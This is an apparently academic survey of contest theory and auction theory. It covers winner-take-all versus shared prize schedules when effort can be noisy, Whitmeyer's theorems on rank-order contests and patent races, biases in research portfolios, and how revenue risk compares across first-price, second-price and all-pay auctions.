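For example, suppose three players each have a cost of x² for effort x up to 0.4, and each further unit of effort costs only 0.2. This might describe a product that is hard to get working but easy to extend. Under winner-take-all, m is 0.2. With probability 0.49, a player exerts effort 0.2 and gambles, which gives an output between 0 and 0.6. Otherwise the player produces a higher output directly, with an effort between 0.6 and 4.4. Under equal-except-last, m is 0.25, the probability of gambling is 0.28, and the highest output is 1.79.

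Average output is 1.05 under equal-except-last and 1.26 under winner-take-all. Combining the equal-except-last prizes with the effective cost from the winner-take-all contest separates the two effects. Average output is then 1.15, so the effective-cost effect adds 0.10 and the prize effect adds another 0.12.

The effective-cost effect is positive here because the lower m reduces the effective cost of every output relative to zero. This effect produces a first-order increase in output, and together with the prize effect it produces an increase in the increasing convex order. The players' payoff falls from 0.063 to 0.04 as a result.

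Kim and colleagues prove that winner-take-all dominates every other schedule in this sense when costs are convex and then concave. Their argument covers only transfers that take money from the lowest positive prize, which eventually lead to winner-take-all when repeated, so it does not show that every step towards inequality helps. Some intermediate schedules have several symmetric equilibria. In one of their four-player examples, prizes of about 0.256, 0.25, 0.244 and 0 produce three. Winner-take-all has only one, which dominates even the most productive equilibrium of any other schedule.

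If c is concave and then convex, the effective cost follows c at low outputs and then becomes a straight line tangent to c at a higher effort m. Players sometimes randomise over low efforts, and otherwise exert m and gamble. When prize money moves to first place, the line pivots around the point of tangency and becomes steeper, so effective cost falls for outputs below m and rises for outputs above it. For a small change in prizes, the fall and the rise have offsetting effects on average output, because m is also the average output over the range where players gamble. The prize effect remains and is positive, so more unequal prizes always raise average output. But the higher effective cost of high outputs is a disadvantage for an organiser who mainly wants an outstanding result.

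Suppose the first 0.25 units of effort cost 1 per unit, the next 0.75 cost 0.2 per unit, and any further effort costs 1 per unit. Players who gamble exert exactly 1 unit of effort under both rules. The straight part of the effective cost has a slope of 0.25 under equal-except-last and 0.38 under winner-take-all. Switching from equal-except-last to winner-take-all raises average output from 0.80 to 0.83 and the expected highest output from 1.20 to 1.52. The effective-cost effect alone would have lowered the expected highest output to 1.13.

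| Shape of c | Effective cost of output | Output under winner-take-all, compared with any other schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Concave | Equal to c | Larger in the increasing convex order |
| Convex | Straight line | Larger in the convex order, with the same mean |
| Convex, then concave | Straight line, then c | Larger in the increasing convex order |
| Concave, then convex | c, then straight line | Mean at least as high; no general ranking of the distributions |

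Kim and colleagues have only partial results for cost functions that change curvature more than once. With these functions, the effective cost can have several straight parts, and their number can change with the prizes. They found no case in which another prize schedule produces higher average output than winner-take-all, and they conjecture that none exists.

### Whitmeyer's rank-order theorem

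Kim and colleagues derive the cost of an output distribution from a specific technology, effort plus free noise. Whitmeyer begins with the cost of the distribution itself and does not specify how players produce it. As in the earlier laboratory example, that cost is Υ(z), where the index z is the average of γ(x) and performance x lies between 0 and 1. Whitmeyer's theorem on rank-order contests assumes that:

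- γ is continuous, strictly increasing and concave, with γ(0) = 0;
- Υ is increasing and convex, with a continuous slope;
- zΥ′(z) is strictly increasing in z;
- Υ′(0)γ(1) is greater than 1;
- the prizes sum to one, last place gets nothing, and first prize is strictly larger than second.

Under these assumptions each schedule has a unique symmetric equilibrium, and making the prizes more unequal raises performance in the increasing convex order.

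The fourth assumption keeps players away from the upper limit of 1, because putting probability there would cost more than any prize is worth. The third makes the equilibrium value of z unique. If a player moves a small probability δ from performance x to a higher performance y, z rises by δ[γ(y) − γ(x)] and the cost rises by about Υ′(z) times that amount. All marginal costs are therefore proportional to Υ′(z), which depends on the player's whole distribution.

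The prize budget fixes this scale, because the average marginal cost, zΥ′(z), must equal the average prize, 1/n, however the organiser divides the money among the ranks above last. More unequal prizes therefore only spread out γ(x), and because γ is concave, this spread raises average performance. If Υ(0) = 0, each player's payoff is 1/n − Υ(z), also the same under every prize schedule. In the earlier example with Υ(z) = 2z + 4.5z² and three players, the payoff is 1/18.

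The requirement that first prize exceed second is probably stronger than necessary. Whitmeyer uses it to show that players choose no single performance level between 0 and 1 with positive probability, because a player tied for first at that level would gain by pulling slightly ahead. For a performance of zero, Whitmeyer instead considers the case in which all players tie. A player who pulls ahead then receives first prize rather than an equal share of the budget, which is a gain even if first and second prize are equal. The same reasoning appears to work at every other level.

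### Two meanings of convex cost

A cost can be convex in effort or convex in the distribution, and the two properties have different effects. Cost is convex in effort if each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. It is convex in the distribution if mixing two distributions never costs more than the average of their separate costs:

C(tF + (1 − t)G) ≤ tC(F) + (1 − t)C(G), for every t between 0 and 1.

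In the ordinary all-pay contest, the cost of a distribution is the average of c(x). This cost is linear in the distribution even if c is steeply curved, because a player who tosses a coin to choose between two distributions has an expected cost equal to the average of their costs.

This changes when players can add noise at no cost. With c(x) = x², tossing a coin between efforts of 0 and 1, which cost 0 and 1, costs ½ on average. A player can get the same distribution of output at a cost of ¼ by choosing a steady effort of ½ and adding noise. Kim and colleagues show that the minimum cost of producing a distribution is always convex in the distribution. If c is concave, this minimum cost is linear, because adding noise never lowers the cost of producing a distribution.

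In Whitmeyer's model, Υ makes the cost convex in the distribution, while γ determines how the cost curves in performance. The theorem requires γ to be concave, so it does not contradict the finding that unequal prizes discourage effort when costs are convex in effort. Replacing γ(x) with x² in the three-player example confirms that γ determines whether more unequal prizes raise or lower average performance. Υ is as convex as before and marginal cost is now 3x², but more unequal prizes now lower average performance, from 0.314 with prizes of ⅔, ⅓ and 0 to 0.289 under winner-take-all.

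The two models partly overlap. If Υ is linear, Whitmeyer's contest is the ordinary all-pay contest with a concave cost, in which players would not use free noise. If γ(x) = x, the cost is Υ(z), where z is average performance. Kim and colleagues' players face this cost when c is convex, with c as Υ, because they exert one fixed effort and obtain the rest of the distribution for free. Whitmeyer's condition zΥ′(z) = 1/n then becomes m·c′(m) = 1/n. The quadratic example satisfies this equation but not all of Whitmeyer's assumptions, since x² has zero slope at zero and performance under winner-take-all can exceed 1.

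Elsewhere, neither model contains the other. Kim and colleagues allow c to change curvature and the first and second prizes to be equal, but noise must be free and fair. Whitmeyer allows a strictly concave γ together with a strictly convex Υ, but the cost must depend on a single index. This index keeps marginal costs on the same scale when prizes change. In Kim and colleagues' model, the effective cost can change with the prizes, which makes mixed cost shapes harder to analyse.

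### Costly risk and evidence

Free risk is a strong assumption. Trying a more unusual design may take extra effort in creative work, while reducing errors takes effort in manufacturing. Kim and colleagues argue that a small cost of either kind would probably not overturn the advantage of winner-take-all unless c is convex throughout the relevant range. If it is, all schedules give the same average effort when risk is free, so even a small cost breaks the tie. A cost of taking risk then favours equal-except-last, whose equilibrium needs the least spread, while a cost of avoiding risk favours winner-take-all.

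In *Grind or Gamble*, Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016) ran a contest experiment in which participants could invest in raising the average and the spread of their performance. Under winner-take-all, they invested substantially in spread, as theory predicted. This supports the idea that contestants use risk when they can, but the experiment does not test the prediction for noise that requires no investment.

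That prediction is unusually easy to refute, because a contest with shared prizes that produced higher average effort than winner-take-all would contradict Kim and colleagues' model for every cost function they analyse. That result would be consistent with models of all-pay contests without noise, if costs are convex, or with models of tournaments in which players cannot control luck and its distribution has heavy tails. Kim and colleagues expect winner-take-all to be more common in research, architecture and investment banking than in manufacturing or customer service, where results depend mostly on effort and on following procedures. Comparing industries would provide weaker evidence than changing prizes in a controlled way, because sponsors in creative fields often use only the best entry and would favour a large first prize anyway.

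### A risk-averse organiser

With convex costs and free risk, average output is the same under every schedule, so sharing prizes reduces variability without lowering average output. In the three-player quadratic example, the standard deviation of each player's output is 0.18 under equal-except-last and 0.37 under winner-take-all. Equal-except-last second-order dominates every other schedule that gives last place nothing, so every risk-averse organiser should at least weakly prefer it. Kim and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that an organiser who values output but dislikes variability "always faces a tradeoff", which depends on the organiser's preferences and not on the players' costs.

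With concave costs, there is a trade-off between average output and risk. If effort x costs √x, moving from equal-except-last to winner-take-all raises average output from 0.133 to 0.2 but triples its standard deviation. An organiser who values each output y at √y would be indifferent between the two schedules. With quadratic costs, the same organiser would prefer equal-except-last, which gives an average value of 0.61, compared with 0.55 under winner-take-all. The organiser's best choice therefore depends on the players' cost function.

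Kim and colleagues give the example of a public research funder that wants to support a broad range of work and so would spread its money over many projects. If the projects' results are independent and the funder cares about their total, good and bad results partly offset each other, so a funder with hundreds of projects has less reason to give up average output for lower risk. Shocks that hit every project at once would not cancel out, but the model does not include any.

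An organiser may know that costs are convex but not whether contestants can gamble. Equal-except-last is then the safer choice for anyone risk-neutral or risk-averse about output, because it gives the highest average output if contestants cannot gamble, and the same average with less spread if they can. A sponsor who will use only the best entry has more reason to choose winner-take-all if contestants can gamble. In the quadratic example, winner-take-all raises the expected highest output by 12% without risk-taking and by 33% with it.

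## Research races compared with the efficient outcome

Firms racing for the same discovery may do more research than is in their joint interest. Economists test this by comparing the equilibrium with the choice of a hypothetical planner who sets every firm's strategy to maximise total value minus total cost. When research is uncertain, the equilibrium and the planner's choice are both distributions, and first-order dominance can rank them.

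### A patent race

In Whitmeyer's patent race, each of n firms chooses a distribution for the time T at which it makes the discovery, where T = ∞ means never. The firms' discovery times are independent. The first firm to make the discovery wins a prize of 1, which is worth e^(−rt) today if it arrives at time t, and the others win nothing. As in Whitmeyer's rank-order contests, each firm's cost depends on the whole distribution it chooses.

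Suppose the discount rate r is 0.1 per year and a firm's fastest rival will make the discovery in year 10. If the firm makes it in year 9, it gains a prize worth 0.407. Without the firm, the discovery would have come a year later and been worth 0.368. The planner counts only the difference, 0.039, as a gain, because the other 0.368 comes at the rival's expense.

More generally, let M be the time of the earliest discovery by a rival, and let L(t) be the expected value of a quantity that equals e^(−rM) if M is later than t and 0 otherwise. A firm that discovers at t takes L(t) from its rivals on average, so its expected prize exceeds its contribution to total value by L(t).

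Let F be the cdf of each firm's discovery time in a symmetric equilibrium and G the cdf that the planner would give every firm. Whitmeyer proves that F(t) ≥ G(t) at every t. Firms therefore discover earlier in equilibrium at every quantile, and so does the fastest of them. (Since earlier times are smaller numbers, the planner's distribution of times is the one that first-order dominates.) The February 2026 version of the paper assumes that:

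- cost is a convex, continuous and smooth function of the distribution;
- the marginal cost of placing probability at time t depends only on t and on the probability of having discovered by t, and does not fall as that probability rises;
- as t grows, this marginal cost approaches the marginal cost of never discovering, but it is higher at every finite t;
- the marginal cost of discovering immediately exceeds that of never discovering by more than the prize is worth.

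The proof uses each firm's net return at time t, which is the expected prize from discovering at t, minus the marginal cost. In equilibrium, the net return is the same at every time firms use and no higher at any other time. The planner's condition is the same, but it applies to the net return minus L(t).

The common level is also the same in both cases. If every firm were sure to discover by some last date, a firm that discovered only on that date would certainly lose, and could save money by taking longer. The planner would save money in the same way. Both distributions must therefore include arbitrarily late times or a chance of never discovering, where the prize is worth nothing and only the limiting marginal cost remains.

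Suppose that F(t) < G(t) at some time t that the planner uses. Rivals are then less likely to have discovered by t in equilibrium than under the planner, so the expected prize at t is higher, and the marginal cost is no higher. The net return at t is therefore above its level under the planner, which is at least the common level because L(t) cannot be negative. A firm could gain by moving probability to t, so F would not be an equilibrium. Hence F(t) ≥ G(t) at every time the planner uses. Between those times, G is flat and F cannot fall, so F ≥ G everywhere.

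### A delay of seven years

Suppose the marginal cost of placing probability on discovery at time t is k·e^(−ρt), with k > 1 and ρ > r. Immediate discovery then costs more than the prize is worth, but waiting reduces the cost faster than it reduces the value of the prize. If ρ were no greater than r, no firm would do any research.

The marginal cost of never discovering is zero, so the net return is zero at every time firms use. A firm wins at t if all n − 1 rivals are still searching, and hence

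e^(−rt)[1 − F(t)]ⁿ⁻¹ = k·e^(−ρt), so [1 − F(t)]ⁿ⁻¹ = k·e^(−(ρ − r)t).

This holds from t = ln k/(ρ − r), when the right-hand side equals 1. No firm discovers before then.

For the planner, a prize of 1 is equivalent to a benefit of r per year for ever after the discovery. The discovery has happened by time t with probability 1 − [1 − G(t)]ⁿ. Integrating by parts turns each firm's cost into the integral of ρk·e^(−ρt)G(t). The planner can therefore choose G(t) separately at each t, to maximise

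r·e^(−rt){1 − [1 − G(t)]ⁿ} − nρk·e^(−ρt)G(t).

Setting the derivative with respect to G(t) to zero gives

[1 − G(t)]ⁿ⁻¹ = (ρ/r)·k·e^(−(ρ − r)t).

The only difference from the equilibrium is the factor ρ/r, which has the same effect as moving the whole distribution later by

ln(ρ/r)/(ρ − r).

With r = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, the delay is about 6.9 years for any number of firms. The table uses these rates and k = 1.5.

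| | 2 firms, equilibrium | 2 firms, planner | 10 firms, equilibrium | 10 firms, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest possible discovery (years) | 4.1 | 11.0 | 4.1 | 11.0 |
| First discovery, on average (years) | 9.1 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 20.0 |
| Expected discounted prize | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.351 | 0.175 |
| Total research cost | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.351 | 0.088 |

In equilibrium the firms spend the whole value of the prize on research, while the planner spends a share r/ρ of it, which is half here. Adding firms delays the first discovery, just as adding contestants lowered the highest effort in winner-take-all contests with identical players.

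### The role of convexity

Changing how a prize budget is divided spreads spending around a fixed average, so the effect on effort depends on the curvature of costs. In the patent race, by contrast, a firm's reward for discovering at any time exceeds its contribution to total value, which shifts the whole distribution in one direction. The resulting first-order ranking would still hold under any increasing change of scale, so it doesn't depend on whether the cost of speed is convex or concave.

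Convexity of cost in the distribution makes each firm's problem well-behaved and helps guarantee that an equilibrium exists. The proof of the ranking relies instead on the second assumption, that marginal cost does not fall as the probability of having discovered rises.

Taken literally, that assumption allows only costs that are linear in the distribution, as in the example. Suppose marginal cost at t rose with the probability of having discovered by t. Moving probability from "never" to year 5 would then raise the marginal cost of year 10, but moving probability from "never" to year 10 would leave the marginal cost of year 5 unchanged. The total cost of making both moves would depend on their order, which is impossible if cost depends only on the final distribution.

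The ranking can still hold when cost is strictly convex in the distribution. Let z be the average of e^(−0.2T), and suppose two firms each have a cost of 1.5z + 3z², with r = 0.1 as before. The marginal cost at time t is (1.5 + 6z)e^(−0.2t), so z determines k. In equilibrium k is 2, and under the planner it is about 1.68. The planner's delay is 5.2 years instead of 6.9, because slower research lowers marginal cost at every date and makes further delay less worthwhile.

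### What the planner leaves out

Whitmeyer's planner must give every firm the same distribution. In the example with k = 1.5, a planner free to treat firms differently would use only one firm and have it discover at exactly 11.0 years. The prize minus the research cost would be 0.167, compared with 0.111 for two firms treated alike and 0.088 for ten. Competition does not always bring discovery sooner than this plan would. With ten competing firms, the first discovery takes 13.1 years on average, although together they spend about twice as much as the single firm would.

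The planner also values the discovery only at what the winner receives, and so resembles a research cartel more than a government. Suppose that the discovery is worth B to society as a whole for each unit of prize. The planner's delay becomes

ln(ρ/(rB))/(ρ − r).

With r = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, the delay disappears when B is 2. If B is 3, competing firms make the discovery about four years too late. The timing is right when the prize is a share r/ρ of the discovery's social value.

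Benefits to the public could easily be this large. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) cites an estimate by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen that the social return to innovation is about twice the private return. A ratio of returns is not the same as B, but the estimate is a good reason not to read Whitmeyer's theorem as evidence that economies do too much research.

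The same caution applies to a result on product quality in the February 2026 version of Whitmeyer's paper. Firms choose distributions of quality, the best product wins all the customers, and demand rises with its quality. Equilibrium quality first-order dominates the planner's choice, but this planner counts the firms' profits but not customers' gains from better products.

Whitmeyer suggested that schools competing over the quality of their students might overinvest and produce too much variance. The second claim doesn't follow from first-order dominance. Suppose the better of two firms earns its quality q, and the marginal cost of quality is 0.1q² up to 0.8 and then rises almost vertically. Each firm reaches the limit of 0.8 with probability 92% in equilibrium and 84% under the planner, and its quality is otherwise uniformly distributed below the limit. The equilibrium therefore has higher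 quality and lower variance than the planner's solution.

### Do firms take too much risk?

Much of the older literature asked whether firms take the socially optimal amount of risk. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) found that competing firms may research too fast while taking too little risk. *Is the market biased against risky R&D?* (De Meza and Klette, 1986) contradicted the finding about risk, showing that when the distribution of invention times is symmetric, the market never takes too little risk and may take too much. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) concluded that whether firms take too much or too little risk depends on how skewed the discovery dates are and how risk-averse the decision-makers are.

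The framework in Dasgupta and Maskin's *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) helps explain the disagreement. Two firms produce results x₁ and x₂, which may measure quality or speed. Society benefits only from the better result, and the winner receives its full value. If the rival's result has density f, a firm with result x takes ∫₀ˣ s f(s) ds from the rival on average. This amount always increases with x, so firms overvalue first-order improvements. Dasgupta and Maskin therefore find that the market's projects first-order dominate the efficient ones, as in Whitmeyer's later theorem.

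A mean-preserving spread increases the expected amount taken from the rival if that amount is convex in x, which it is where x·f(x) rises. This is Dasgupta and Maskin's condition for excessive risk. In their example, one firm's result is uniform between 4 and 5, and the other can choose the same distribution or a uniform one between 3 and 6. The wider distribution raises the second firm's expected reward by 0.28 and lowers its rival's by 0.06, so society gains 0.22. If the riskier project costs an extra 0.25, the firm will choose it although society would be better off without it.

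When discovery dates replace quality, the amount taken from rivals is L(t), which is convex where e^(−rt) times the density of M falls with t. Firms can undervalue risk if that density rises steeply over the relevant dates. If dates are symmetrically distributed, the rising and falling halves of the density would offset each other without discounting. Discounting gives the early half more weight, so firms overvalue risk. This fits the result of de Meza and Klette, and the role of skewness in the result of Bhattacharya and Mookherjee.

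Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, used a contest model of product innovation and found that competing firms take too little risk from society's standpoint. Whitmeyer's theorem cannot settle whether they do, because a first-order ranking does not determine which distribution is more spread out. In the example with a 6.9-year delay, discovery times are equally spread out in equilibrium and under the planner.

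### Choosing the same approach or the same problem

Whitmeyer assumes that firms' results are independent, but two laboratories using the same method may succeed or fail together. Suppose a standard method works with probability ½, and a prize of 1 goes to the only laboratory that succeeds or is split equally if both do. If both use the standard method, society gets the discovery half the time and each laboratory expects ¼. If one switches to an independent method that works with probability s, it expects 0.75s, so it switches only if s exceeds ⅓. Society would benefit from the switch at any positive s, because the second method might work when the first fails.

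Dasgupta and Maskin find this bias towards similar projects when an unusual approach costs more or is less likely to work. When a laboratory moves away from its rival, the rival becomes more likely to succeed alone, but the laboratory ignores that benefit. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, by contrast, find that neither firms nor society has any preference for correlation in itself. In the working-paper version, *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (1984), firms choose how much weight to give different "knowledge bases", and these weights affect both how risky their research is and how closely it resembles a rival's.

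Firms may also crowd into the same problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani fix the total number of researchers, so there cannot be too much research overall, and let each choose a problem. In their simplest case, there are two researchers and two problems. One researcher solves a problem with probability p, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability q, which is less than 2p. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.75, both choose the more valuable problem if it is worth at least 1⅓ times as much as the other, but having both work on it is efficient only if it is worth at least twice as much.

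Over time, researchers solve the best problems too soon, and the distribution of values among the remaining problems is stochastically dominated by the one a planner would leave. Larger patents would not help, because they reward solutions, and the inefficiency arises because nobody owns the unsolved problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that Mortensen showed in 1982 that a single patent race is efficient when someone owns the opportunity to innovate. For many problems at once, they suggest subsidising less profitable lines of research, funded partly by levies on patent profits.

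## Auction formats with equal average revenue

In a contest with identical players and linear costs, redistributing a fixed prize budget spreads effort around an unchanged mean. Changing an auction's payment rule can likewise spread revenue around an unchanged mean. Under standard assumptions, first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions yield the same average revenue, so the convex order is again the natural way to compare their revenues. Adding bidders, or replacing risk-neutral bidders with risk-averse ones, raises first-price bids across the whole distribution.

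### Revenue equivalence

Riley and Samuelson (1981), in *Optimal Auctions*, compare auctions of a single object under these assumptions:

- each bidder knows their own value, and all values are independent draws from the same distribution;
- bidders are risk-neutral and all use the same bidding rule, in which a higher value means a higher bid;
- the highest bidder wins;
- a bidder with the lowest possible value, here zero, has an expected payoff of zero.

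Every auction that meets these conditions yields the same expected revenue. This result is the revenue equivalence theorem, and Myerson proved a more general version at about the same time.

The earlier argument about copying a rival's bid in an all-pay auction also proves this theorem. In every format, a bidder's expected payoff rises with their value v at a rate equal to their probability of winning, F(v)ⁿ⁻¹. A bidder with the lowest possible value has an expected payoff of zero, so the expected payoff at each value is the same in every format. The expected payment is the expected value won minus the expected payoff, so it is the same too.

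With two bidders and values uniform from 0 to 1, a bidder with value v expects to pay v²/2 in an all-pay, first-price or second-price auction. The all-pay bidder always pays exactly this amount. In the other two formats, the bidder wins with probability v and pays only after winning. The first-price winner pays v/2, and the second-price winner pays the rival's value, which averages v/2. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026) notes that the all-pay bid is always the first-price bid times the probability of winning. Averaged over all values, each bidder pays 1/6, so expected revenue is 1/3 in each format.

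The theorem also covers more unusual rules. In Riley and Samuelson's "sad loser" auction, the higher of two bidders wins the object and pays nothing, while the loser pays their own bid. Without their entry fee, the equilibrium bid is v²/(2(1 − v)), so a bidder with a value of 0.9 bids 4.05. Average revenue is still 1/3, but its variance is infinite.

The theorem fails if the object can go to someone with a lower value. Some house sales give a tenant the right to match any offer, so the tenant sometimes buys the house although the other buyer values it more. Riley and Samuelson calculate that with two uniform values and a minimum price of ½, the seller earns 3/8 on average under this rule, compared with 5/12 in a first-price auction with the same minimum.

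With equal averages, first-order dominance cannot separate two formats, so a seller's choice between them depends only on attitudes to risk.

### The second-price auction adds noise

Let A be the highest of the n values and B the second-highest. The second-price auction yields B. The first-price auction yields b(A), where b is the equilibrium bidding rule. Given that a bidder has value v and wins, the average payment must be the same in both formats, because the probability of winning and the expected payment are the same. Hence

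b(v) = E[B | A = v].

The winning first-price bid is the expected second-highest value given the highest. The second-price revenue is therefore

B = b(A) + (B − b(A)),

where the term in brackets averages zero given A, and so also given b(A). This is the "plus noise" form of the convex order, so second-price revenue is a mean-preserving spread of first-price revenue. Every risk-averse seller at least weakly prefers the first-price auction.

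Suppose two bidders have independent values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and let A be the higher value and B the lower. Revenue is B in the second-price auction and A/2 in the first-price auction. Given A, B is uniform from 0 to A, so its average is A/2. The variance of A is 1/18, so first-price revenue has a variance of 1/72. Second-price revenue has a variance of 1/18, of which 3/72 comes from the variation of B around A/2. All-pay revenue is the sum of two independent bids, each with a variance of 1/45, so its variance is 2/45.

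| Two bidders, values uniform from 0 to 1 | First-price | All-pay | Second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean revenue | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Variance | 1/72 | 2/45 | 1/18 |
| Highest possible revenue | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of revenue below 0.1 | 4% | 16% | 19% |
| Equivalent sure payment for a seller with utility √x | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.284 |

For a seller with utility √x, the certainty equivalent of revenue is about 11% lower in the second-price auction than in the first-price one. This difference matters much less to a platform that runs thousands of independent auctions a day than to a government selling one valuable licence, because the platform's high and low revenues offset each other.

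### Payments from losing bidders

The noise argument does not cover the all-pay auction, where losers also pay. *Revenue Variance Minimization* (Bojko, McAfee and colleagues, 2024) proves that first-price revenue is still the smallest in the convex order among all formats that give the object to the highest-value bidder and never pay bidders.

In a first-price auction, a bidder with value v pays only when they win, and the price is then b(v). When they lose, the price is higher. In any other format, the bidder pays the same amount on average but may pay some of it when they lose. The other format thus shifts revenue from occasions when first-price revenue is low to occasions when it is higher. Let P be first-price revenue and R revenue in the other format. For any convex g, g(R) ≥ g(P) + g′(P)(R − P). The last term has a nonnegative average because g′(P) rises with P, so the average of g(R)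 is at least the average of g(P).

Total revenue is less risky in the first-price auction than in the all-pay auction because exactly one first-price bidder pays, which makes the bidders' payments negatively correlated, whereas all-pay payments are independent. Each bidder's own payment, however, is less risky in the all-pay auction, where it is certain once they know their value. In the uniform example, the variance of one bidder's payment is 0.022 in the all-pay auction and 0.035 in the first-price auction.

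More bidders make the difference larger.

| Variance of revenue, uniform values | 2 bidders | 3 bidders | 10 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| Second-price | 0.056 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| All-pay | 0.044 | 0.107 | 0.319 |

Revenue has the highest variance in the second-price auction when there are two bidders, and in the all-pay auction when there are three or more. If ten all-pay bidders all have values near 1, each bids almost 0.9 and the seller receives nearly nine times what the object is worth to any of them.

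The requirement that the seller never pay bidders is essential. Bojko and colleagues describe a scheme by Esö and Futó that removes all revenue risk by dropping this requirement. With two uniform values v and w, the first bidder pays 1/6 + v²/2 − w²/2 and the second pays 1/6 + w²/2 − v²/2. The seller's revenue is always 1/3, but a losing bidder may have to pay and the seller may have to pay a bidder.

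### Reserve prices and a risk-averse seller

Waehrer, Harstad and Rothkopf (1998), in *Auction Form Preferences of Risk-Averse Bid Takers*, assume that bidders are symmetric and risk-neutral and have independent private information. They find that every risk-averse seller prefers a first-price auction with a suitable reserve price (a minimum bid) to any other standard auction. They also find that more risk-averse sellers set lower reserve prices in both first-price and second-price auctions.

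An example with two bidders, whose values are independent and uniform on [0, 1], illustrates the second result. Riley and Samuelson show that, if an unsold object is worthless to the seller, a reserve price of ½ maximises average revenue, raising it from 1/3 to 5/12. But with this reserve the object goes unsold a quarter of the time, and the variance of first-price revenue quadruples from 0.014 to 0.059. A seller with utility √x has an expected utility of 0.559 with a reserve of ½ and 0.566 with none. The best reserve for this seller is about 0.3, which gives an expected utility of 0.591.

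An entry fee can exclude the same low-value bidders as a reserve price, but losing bidders also pay it. Waehrer and colleagues find that if two first-price auctions exclude the same bidders, every risk-averse seller prefers the one with the lower fee.

### More bidders raise every first-price bid

Let V(p) be the quantile function of values. A first-price bidder at quantile p bids the average of the highest rival value, given that all n − 1 rivals are below p. The highest rival is then below quantile s with probability (s/p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the bid is

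b(p) = ∫ V(s) · (n − 1)sⁿ⁻²/pⁿ⁻¹ ds, with s running from 0 to p.

This is a weighted average of the value quantiles below p. Adding a bidder lowers (s/p)ⁿ⁻¹ at every s below p, which moves weight to higher quantiles. Since V is increasing, the bid rises at every p. With uniform values the bid is (n − 1)p/n, so adding a third bidder raises the bid at each p from p/2 to 2p/3.

In all-pay auctions with private uniform values, by contrast, adding a third bidder makes bidders with low values bid less and those with high values bid more. Bidders with low values bid less because they become less likely to win but still pay their whole bid. A first-price bidder pays only after winning, so the incentive to bid more depends on the proportional increase in the probability of winning. Each additional rival makes that proportional increase larger.

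Adding a bidder to the first-price auction also raises the price in the first-order sense, because each bidder bids more and the seller takes the highest of more bids. When values are uniform, the median price rises from 0.35 with two bidders to 0.53 with three. In the second-price auction nobody changes their bid, but the second-highest of more values is larger, so the median price rises from 0.29 to 0.50. Any seller who prefers more money to less benefits from the extra bidder, whatever their attitude to risk.

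### Risk-averse bidders

Suppose that every bidder has the same increasing, concave utility function u, with u(0) = 0. A first-price bidder who raises their bid gives up some profit when they win in return for a better chance of winning. The equilibrium bidding rule satisfies

b′(v) = (n − 1) · f(v)/F(v) · u(v − b)/u′(v − b),

where f is the density of values. For a risk-neutral bidder the last fraction is the profit, v − b. Greater risk aversion makes it larger, because a risk-averse bidder cares more about getting some profit than about adding to it.

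Riley and Samuelson use this equation to show that more risk-averse bidders bid more at every value. The two bidding rules start at the same point. Wherever they would meet again, the more risk-averse bidders' rule is steeper, so it cannot fall below the other. With utility xᵃ and uniform values, the bid is

b(v) = (n − 1)v/(n − 1 + a).

If two bidders have utility √x, each bids 2v/3, exactly as three risk-neutral bidders would. Average revenue rises from 1/3 to 4/9.

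In the second-price auction, bidding your value remains the best rule whatever your attitude to risk, so average revenue stays at 1/3. A risk-neutral seller therefore now also prefers the first-price auction. In *Optimal Auctions with Risk Averse Buyers*, Maskin and Riley (1984) prove for a broader class of preferences that a winner with any given value pays more on average in the first-price auction. A risk-averse seller gains from both the higher average and the removal of noise.

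Bidders' risk aversion raises first-price revenue in the sense of first-order dominance, but that revenue dominates second-price revenue only in the second-order sense. In the √x example, the first-price auction never yields more than 2/3, while the second-price auction yields more than 0.7 with probability 9%. A seller who must raise 0.7 to repay a debt would therefore choose the second-price auction.

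The effect of risk aversion on bids depends on the risk a bidder faces. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *On Risk Aversion in Auctions*, describe a high first-price bid as insurance against losing. They find that when symmetric bidders know their own values, greater risk aversion raises first-price bids, even if those values are correlated. But if a second-price bidder does not know what the object will be worth, winning is a gamble, and greater risk aversion lowers bids. For example, suppose the object will be worth 0 or 1 with equal odds, whatever others bid. A risk-neutral bidder bids 0.5. A bidder with wealth of 1 and utility √x, applied to final wealth, bids 0.4375, the price at which they are indifferent between winning and losing.

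### Correlated values

Revenue equivalence fails when a bidder's value helps predict the others' values. Its proof assumes that a bidder with a higher value could copy a lower-value bidder's bid and expect to make the same payment. If values are positively correlated, the bidder with the higher value expects stronger rivals, so winning with the copied bid means paying more on average in a second-price auction but the same amount in a first-price auction. High-value bidders therefore keep less surplus in the second-price auction, and the seller gets more.

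Suppose two bidders each have a value of 0, 1 or 2. A bidder with value 1 considers all three values equally likely for the rival. A bidder with value 2 assigns them probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and a bidder with value 0 assigns them 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Average revenue is 0.70 in the second-price auction and 0.65 in the first-price auction. But revenue is less risky in the first-price auction, and a seller with utility √x still prefers that format, with an expected utility of 0.69 compared with 0.58.

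Papers in this literature usually assume affiliation, a strong form of positive correlation. *The Role of Prescreening in Auctions with Predictions* (2025) cites Krishna and Morgan's finding that, under affiliation, all-pay auctions yield more revenue on average than first-price auctions, while all-pay and second-price auctions have no general ranking.

In an English auction, the price rises openly until only one bidder remains. With independent private values, this format is equivalent to a second-price auction. Maskin and Riley note that, under affiliation, Milgrom and Weber showed that risk-neutral bidders bid more on average in the English auction. *Winner's bliss* (2026) finds the opposite ranking when the uncertainty is "horizontal", meaning it concerns bidders' tastes rather than the object's quality.

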